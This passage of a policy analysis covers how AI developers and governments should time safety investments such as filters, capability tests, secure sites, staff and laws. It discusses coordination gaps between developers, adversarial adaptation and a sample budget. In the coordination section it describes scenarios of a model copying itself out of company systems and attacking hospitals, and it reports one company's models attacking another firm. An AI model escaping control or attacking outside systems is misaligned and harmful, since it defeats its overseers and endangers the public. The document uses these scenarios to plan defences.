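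The decision may still have been right. Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about version 3.0 but became more positive after studying it. They argue that if Anthropic was never going to pause, it was better to say so. The old rule also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because the consequences would have been so serious. The new risk reports cover some models that the company uses only internally, and Anthropic must explain in them why it went ahead. Existing safeguards stayed in place. But Anthropic still sets its own goals and grades its own progress, and Williams and Freund fear that other companies will weaken their promises without publishing anything in exchange.

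The pauses later in the year complicate both readings. OpenAI stopped work twice, and Anthropic delayed a model even though it had given up its promise to do so nine months earlier. Competition evidently leaves companies some room to slow down. But all the pauses were partial, most lasted weeks, and the companies chose when to end them. They are weak evidence of what a developer would do if its safeguards needed another year and a competitor was about to release a similar model.

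### The coordination gap

Even a framework that a company follows perfectly covers only that company. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) argues that the frameworks focus on preventing harm and include little about how developers, governments and infrastructure operators would act together if prevention failed. Each company sets its own triggers by type of danger, and none knows how the others would respond when they reach their triggers. As a result, the most important conversations would happen for the first time during a crisis.

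Some events also fall between the categories. A model might copy itself out of a company's systems but be unable to improve itself, or a cyberattack might disable safety controls in a biology laboratory. Mengesha finds no explicit triggers or response plans for such cases.

Mengesha argues that companies prepare too little for shared emergencies because each one pays for its own preparation while most of the benefit goes to others. Vague plans also leave managers free to bargain with regulators and react to competitors.

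According to the paper, the frameworks contain firm promises to halt or withhold models that lack the required safeguards. Anthropic's framework has not contained such a promise since February, which if anything strengthens the case for coordination. The Hugging Face incident also supports that case. One company's models attacked another company, and four weeks after OpenAI disclosed this, Forlini reported that the public still did not know whether OpenAI had known about the attacks on the other services.

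Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry, which would work like this:

1. An independent panel chooses a set of scenarios, such as a model that escapes and starts attacking hospitals.
2. Developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies each file a plan that specifies what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they have set aside.
3. A public authority compares the plans and looks for gaps, overlaps and conflicts.
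4. Drills and real incidents show which scenarios and plans need to change.

Suppose a developer's plan assumes that a cloud provider will cut off an escaped model within an hour, but the provider plans to wait for a court order. Neither plan looks wrong by itself, but a reviewer who reads both would see the conflict within minutes.

Companies that file good plans could get lighter regulation, access to public computing or a better chance at government contracts. They might also post a bond and lose it if they don't act when their own trigger is reached. Other fields have parts of such a system. The International Health Regulations require countries to report certain outbreaks within a fixed time, and nuclear agencies share a scale for rating accidents.

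Mengesha acknowledges several weaknesses. The panel could choose the wrong scenarios. Companies could file impressive plans that they have neither the means nor the intention to carry out, and everyone could mistake a full registry for readiness. Industry might push the panel to leave out awkward scenarios, and officials might use the panel to expand their powers.

A company that loses money when it ignores its own trigger has a good reason to declare a vague trigger or one it will never reach. Plans would also go out of date quickly. A registry with yearly filings would have missed most of Anthropic's 2026 revisions.

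The experimental evidence only partly supports the proposal. Mengesha cites climate games in which players must together contribute enough money to avoid a disaster. They usually cooperate when they know how much is needed, but cooperation collapses when they don't. The equivalent unknown for AI is how capable a model must be before it causes a catastrophe. A registry could not resolve that, though it could show companies how others plan to respond.

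Nobody has tried the registry, so its benefits are speculative. But two or three developers could test the smallest version at little cost, since it needs only a list of scenarios, willing participants, a reviewer and regular exercises. The registry could also make Anthropic's remaining promises more useful, because Anthropic will match careful competitors only if it has strong evidence of what they are doing, and it currently has no dependable way to get that evidence. OpenAI might be willing to take part, since it has offered to develop shared standards with other frontier developers even without government support.

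### Governments' triggers

The US government acted quickly in 2026 but without a published trigger. An executive order in June called for a voluntary arrangement under which developers give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, and it expressly did not require a license. On June 12, three days after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, the Commerce Department used export controls to make the company withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

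Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the administration's system amounts to licensing in practice. The Information reported that in early November the administration was still refusing to release information about it. Export controls let a government stop a model within days, far faster than any legislature could. But developers can't prepare for a trigger they don't know, and outsiders can't check whether officials apply the same trigger to every company.

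*Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), recommended something closer to an adaptive plan. Agencies would write contingency plans for AI risk scenarios and work out how to make testing and information sharing mandatory if voluntary arrangements failed. The paper did not specify how officials would decide that those arrangements had failed, which is the part people are most likely to dispute.

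State laws are slower and much more predictable. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies its main duties to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with over 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, with the same revenue threshold, a 72-hour reporting deadline and fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois has a similar law that starts at the same time and will be the first state law to require annual independent audits, beginning in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

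These thresholds determine whom the law covers, not when a model has become dangerous. They are easy to check and hard to dispute, but like SB 1047's cost threshold, they could miss a cheap but dangerous model. They also impose no extra duties on a large company when its next model turns out to be far better at hacking.

Legal requirements also change what companies put in writing. Anthropic meets its legal duties through a separate compliance document, and OpenAI does the same for California and EU law with its *Frontier Governance Framework*. A developer can therefore keep its more ambitious promises in a voluntary policy and revise them whenever it likes. Auditors in Illinois will make more difference if they check whether a company followed the framework it had at the time, not just whether it has one.

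## Which method suits which AI investment

Developers and lawmakers have attached triggers to very different safeguards, from filters that take weeks to change to buildings that take years. The argument for planning such investments the way water agencies do, with DMDU methods, rests on five premises:

1. The uncertainty about AI threats is deep.
2. Some defenses take longer to build than the threats take to change.
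3. Indicators give enough warning.
4. Someone with authority will act on them.
5. The options stay open in the meantime.

An adaptive pathway needs all five conditions, but a robust measure that planners build today needs only deep uncertainty and a long lead time. A program whose indicators are useless can therefore still use RDM to decide what to build.

### Where the premises hold

Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025) conclude in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* that AI governance faces deep uncertainty because AI behaves like other complex systems. Training models on synthetic data creates feedback loops, and links between AI and critical infrastructure let one failure set off others. Deep uncertainty matters for investments that must still be useful more than two years from now, such as a secure site, a team of specialists or a law. A team that retrains a filter every month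 faces only ordinary uncertainty, because it only has to guess what attackers will do next month.

Secure sites, specialist teams and laws take longer to put in place than the threats take to change. Capability tests do too, though less obviously. AISI's hardest test took five months to build, and at the UK government's estimated pace, the best models would become about 2.4 times as capable in that time.

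The evidence on warning time comes mostly from the Mythos announcement, which gave five months' notice. That is enough time to put a filter in place and nearly enough to finish a half-prepared site, but far too little to build a new site, train a team or pass a law.

It is harder to be confident that someone will act. *Designing a Robust Decision–Based National Security Policy Process* (Popper, 2022) describes what the economist Herbert Simon called uncertainty absorption. Analysts know how weak their evidence is, but the summaries they send to their superiors leave this out. A director may see a test score just below the trigger without learning that it could easily be ten points off. Mengesha adds that false alarms damage a trigger's credibility and create pressure to relax standards. People are most likely to act when the person running the measure can do so alone and cheaply, as with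 a filter, and least likely when acting means paying for construction or passing a law.

Whether an option stays open depends on whether someone else can take it away. An engineer can retrain a filter whenever it seems necessary, but if an agency waits to hire an expert, a company may hire them first.

A half-prepared secure site is the only main investment that comes close to meeting all five premises. Filters change too quickly to need a pathway. New sites, specialist teams and laws need long-term planning, but work on them can't wait for a trigger.

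### Attackers adapt to the plan

Attackers can read a developer's safety framework, look for a route it doesn't cover and stay below its triggers. Flood planners don't face this problem, because a river doesn't respond to the published height of a dike.

Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, show how this can make a forecast self-defeating. Suppose a defender ranks five possible attacks by likelihood. An attacker who knows the ranking avoids the top two, because the defender will be ready for them, and the bottom two, because they are too likely to fail. The attacker chooses the third, so the two attacks ranked most likely never happen.

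Keeping the ranking secret doesn't fully solve the problem, because attackers can do their own research. In another of Brown and Cox's examples, the defender thinks attack A has a 30% chance of success and attack B a 60% chance. A successful attack on an undefended target would kill a million people. The defender can guard one target heavily, which cuts the deaths there to 100,000, or guard both lightly, which cuts the deaths at either to 200,000. The attacker picks whichever attack looks more likely to succeed. The expected deaths below follow from these figures.

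| What the attacker can learn first | Guard B heavily | Guard both lightly |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether B would succeed | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether each would succeed | 342,000 | 144,000 |

Guarding only B is better if the attacker learns nothing more. But the defender usually can't know what the attacker will find out, and guarding both has a much lower worst-case loss. Brown and Cox recommend robust optimization for such cases, which means choosing the action with the smallest worst-case expected loss across all the probabilities the attacker might be acting on.

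Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009), in *Nature plays with dice*, reach a similar result for a defender with a limited budget and many sites. When the threat is chance events, the defender should concentrate money on the sites where it does the most good, but when the threat is an adversary, the defender should spread the money to reduce damage at the most vulnerable sites. So the objection is mainly a problem for planners who rely on a forecast of the most likely attack, and it strengthens the case for robustness.

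RAND's *Breaching the Fortress Wall* weakens the idea that a defense will keep working until some known tipping point. It examined how armed groups in Israel, Southeast Asia, Sri Lanka and the United Kingdom responded to new defenses. The groups changed their methods or technology, moved to other targets, or attacked the defense itself. RAND concluded that attackers eventually find ways around most defenses, and that a set of measures defenders can adjust and redeploy is better than a fixed defense. RAND deliberately chose groups that had survived, so the cases overstate how often attackers win. But the hacking units of leading states have also survived, so the findings may still apply to them.

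AI programs can take three precautions:

- They can favor defenses that work even when attackers understand them. A hardware limit on how fast data can leave a building slows down a thief who knows about it, whereas a filter that relies on a secret list of phrases fails once someone works out the list.
- They can choose signposts that attackers don't control. Attackers can keep an incident count low by waiting, but they can't lower a new model's score on a government test.
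- They can make the triggered response cheap to undo, because attackers may set off alarms on purpose. American City & County's *Designing systems to guard against terrorism* reports that the RAND researchers warned of this. A saboteur could exploit OpenAI's rule that staff must pause a training run unless they can quickly show that an alert is false, but the company can restart the run.

Adversarial risk analysis is a more formal option. Planners put probabilities on an opponent's goals, resources and way of thinking, work out what the opponent would probably do, and choose the best response. Banks, Gallego and colleagues (2020) argue in *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)* that this is more realistic than standard game theory, which generally assumes that each side knows what the other believes, but they acknowledge that every version takes significant effort. Experts also disagree about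 the probabilities the method needs when the plan covers a long period, so it suits a narrow decision, such as where to put detectors on a known network, better than a five-year plan.

Defense planners routinely deal with intelligent opponents and have still found DMDU useful. *Defense Resource Planning Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, Warren and colleagues, 2016) applied RDM to the mix of munitions the US military should buy. *Air Force Capability Development Planning* (Leftwich, Knopman and colleagues, 2019) judged DMDU methods suitable for planning future Air Force capabilities. Both teams worked at RAND, where RDM was developed, so this is weak evidence that RDM works better than the alternatives. Popper found no complete system of this kind in US national security planning as late as 2022.

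### The analysis takes too long

Danzig (2011) argues in *Driving in the Dark* that the Pentagon deliberates too slowly to keep up with the conditions it designs for. For example, it took more than two years to act on a request for vehicles that would better protect US troops from roadside bombs. A full DMDU study could add to such delays. If an AI program spent a year on one, its plans would be based on models that were a year old.

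But a study that Danzig cites blames the Pentagon's delay mainly on resistance to the vehicles, not slow analysis. The vehicles were useful mainly in wars that military leaders hoped would be short. A faster computer model would not have overcome that resistance. Danzig proposes a second, rapid decision process for urgent needs, which the defense secretary could invoke without abandoning the slower one.

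Planners can also use much simpler models. Davis (2012), in *Lessons on Planning Under Uncertainty*, writes that 3 to 12 variables are often enough to describe a system simply. With one such model, of how terrorism spreads, an analyst could learn in about an hour which combinations of assumptions mattered. For planners with few resources, the European MEDIATION project suggests "lighter-touch" tests that check options against climate uncertainty alone. AI planners could similarly test each budget item against several rates of AI progress and leave everything else fixed.

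AI can also speed up the modeling. Pei, Lipovetzky and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-assisted Participatory Modeling in Socio-Environmental Planning under Deep Uncertainty*, used ChatGPT 5.2 Instant to turn plain-language descriptions of two planning problems into working Python models, with only a few rounds of human checking and correction for each. One problem was about pollution in a lake, and the other was about how a wind-power producer should bid in an electricity market. The wind-power problem is the fairer test, because the lake problem is a standard benchmark with public code that the AI may have seen in training. Both problems were hypothetical, and the team tested only the first step of planning, defining the problem.

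Stronger AI models have come out since and can probably do more of the work. But *Large Language Models for Agent-Based Modelling* (2025) warns that AI may miss subtle feedbacks, and how attackers respond to a defense is one such feedback. People also still have to agree on what they want, which no model can do for them.

Elaborate analyses are also hard to revise. Popper says the Pentagon's scenarios took so much negotiation between the armed services that nobody wanted to reopen them once everyone had approved them. A one-page model that planners update every quarter may therefore be more useful than a detailed one they build once.

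A month of analysis is well worth it for a site that takes two years to build, but a team working on a filter with a 28-day repair cycle would do better to spend that month fixing it.

### Others can destroy an option

A planner who waits may lose the option to act later. A competitor may buy up the chips, another employer may hire the specialists, or a thief may steal the weights before the site opens. Publishing the opening date gives attackers a reason to strike just before it.

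We can add this risk to the earlier comparison between staging a secure site and building it at once. Suppose there is a probability *q* that, while the developer waits to start construction, someone else takes the chips or the builders it needs and delays the site by a year. In the future where the attacker comes at month 30, such a delay costs $120 million, as much as a missed alarm. Staging is then cheaper on average when

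50 *p*₁ (1 − *a*) > 120 *p*₃ (*m* + *q*)

As before, *p*₁ is the probability of no attacker, *p*₃ is the probability of an attacker at month 30, *a* is the false-alarm rate and *m* is the missed-alarm rate. With the better alarm, the undecided expert should still prefer staging unless *q* exceeds about 31%. If *q* is 10%, a contract reserving the chips and builders would be worth up to $3.6 million to that expert.

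Contracts can protect options that depend on suppliers. Agreements between developers are much harder to enforce, but they might protect some other options, such as delaying a dangerous model without a rival releasing a similar one.

No contract can stop a thief from taking model weights, so the objection holds here. A developer that already has weights worth stealing needs to protect them now, even if it postpones the most expensive protections.

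### A rule for choosing

The facts that matter most are how long a program takes to respond and how much harm can happen in that time:

response time = review interval + decision delay + remaining lead time

The review interval matters because a problem may begin just after one review and go unnoticed until the next. If a single review might miss the problem, planners should allow for two or more intervals.

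- **Iterate** if the program could recover from the worst loss that is plausible within one response time.
- If it couldn't, **stage the work and set a trigger**, provided that the warning time is at least as long as the response time and nobody else can take the option away.
- If neither condition holds, **build ahead**, at least until the remaining work is short enough to use a trigger.

The harder an investment is to reverse, the more evidence planners should want before they build ahead. They can buy something on a guess if they can resell or reuse it, but they should stress-test plans for a building that suits only one purpose. If a single missed alarm could cause an irrecoverable loss, they shouldn't rely on a trigger alone.

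Suppose a filter team reviews its results weekly, decides on a fix within two days and needs a month to make it. It responds to problems in less than six weeks, and most of the harm in that time is recoverable, so the team can iterate.

The choice is less clear for a site prepared for SL5. If its owner checks test results monthly, can release the money in two weeks and needs six months to finish, the response time is seven and a half months. With five months of warning, the site would open two and a half months late. The owner should build ahead until only three and a half months of work remain, or postpone training the model that needs this protection.

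Danzig gives an example of building only the general-purpose part in advance. The US defense research agency DARPA funded a way to make vaccines from a prepared base that works for many diseases. Researchers showed they could produce a million doses against a previously unknown virus within 16 weeks. They didn't need to predict the virus, because they had already done the slow work that any vaccine would require.

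### Six investments

| Investment | Method | Main reason | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse filters | Iterate | Repairs take weeks and engineers can undo them | Estimated repair times |
| Capability testing | Iterate, with one harder test ready in advance | A hard test takes longer to build than capability takes to double | Documented build time for one test |
| Incident response | Build a core team ahead, then iterate through drills | Hiring and rehearsals take longer than five months | Estimated lead time |
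| Model-weight security | Build the slow parts ahead, trigger the rest | Theft is irreversible and a new site takes years | RAND's security levels and an unproven six-month upgrade goal |
| Specialist staff | Build ahead | Expertise takes two to three years to develop | AISI's history |
| Legal authority | Pass flexible powers ahead, with triggers for using them | Legislatures are slow, but regulators with powers can act quickly | Judgment |

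Developers can build filters through iteration alone, except when one failure could help someone make a biological weapon. That loss may be irrecoverable, so the developer should have a strong filter working before it releases the model, and can then improve it through iteration.

An incident response team is useful whatever causes the damage. Jackson draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that some accidents are inevitable in complex, tightly connected systems, however good the safety devices are. Jackson cites a 2026 Deloitte survey of companies already using AI, in which only one in five had a mature system for governing autonomous agents. So the team will probably have work even without a major attack. But funders shouldn't put all their money into response. Zhuang and Bier (2007) criticize planning for all hazards together because it tends to neglect prevention and doesn't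 explicitly account for how attackers will react.

Agencies gain little by waiting to hire specialist staff. In ChinaTalk's *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*, Danzig urges the US Defense Department to develop its own expertise and its relationships with frontier AI companies now, because he considers these the best preparation for an unpredictable future. An agency can move a good tester from hacking to biology much more easily than it can hire one during a crisis.

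Creating legal authority takes perhaps one to two years, judging by California, which vetoed its first frontier AI bill in 2024 and had a law in force by January 2026. Legislators could specify in advance who may demand tests or delay a release, on what evidence and for how long, and let a regulator update the technical thresholds. An expiry date on these powers would limit the damage if they proved unnecessary or officials abused them.

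### One budget for all three methods

*National Security Planning in an Era of Uncertainty* (Davis, 1989) divides a national strategy into a core for the expected future, a part that shapes the environment, and a hedge against surprises. A similar division would work for AI, with building ahead and iteration as the core and a reserve as the hedge.

The following example is an invented government program with $100 million a year, including money for a secure facility for the most dangerous models.

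| Item | $ million | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Slow parts of the secure facility | 35 | Build ahead |
| Specialist staff | 15 | Build ahead |
| Incident response | 8 | Build ahead, then iterate |
| Drafting legal powers | 2 | Build ahead |
| Capability tests | 10 | Iterate |
| Research on filters and monitoring | 8 | Iterate |
| Signposts and a yearly stress test | 2 | Supports all three |
| Reserve | 20 | Released by triggers |

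Managers would review the iterative items every month and could move money between them. They would reconsider the facility only once a year unless a trigger was reached, so that one alarming headline didn't stop construction. Danzig's advice to delay some decisions also applies to the facility. The builders need the shell's design now, but the program can choose the monitoring software a few months before opening.

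The reserve has three parts:

- $3 million becomes available when the best models solve a quarter of the program's hardest hacking test. It pays for work on filters and a replacement test.
- $12 million becomes available when they solve half of it, or when investigators confirm a serious attempt to steal weights. It pays for finishing the facility sooner.
- $5 million is for something nobody listed. The director can spend it after explaining the reason in writing.

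The $12 million is based on the assumptions that faster construction costs $4 million a month and that the government takes three months to approve more money. If approval took a year, this part of the reserve would have to be $48 million, and the program would probably do better to build more of the facility at the start.

The program must also be able to carry unspent money into the next year. Otherwise managers will be tempted to find a reason to spend the reserve before the fiscal year ends, and if a trigger is reached in the last month, there may not be enough time to use the money. If nothing has triggered the reserve for several years, the government can reduce it, but should first check whether the signposts still work.

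The division of the $100 million and the triggers are both judgments. The choice to iterate on filters is fairly secure, because most failures would still be recoverable even if repairs took twice as long as estimated. The choice for model weights is more sensitive to the time estimates. If planners could count on eight months of warning, they could leave the last six months of construction until a trigger was reached. If the final stage takes a year, they should complete far more of the site in advance. The program could replace some of these guesses within a year by timing a filter repair, a round of hiring and a rehearsal of the facility's final stage.
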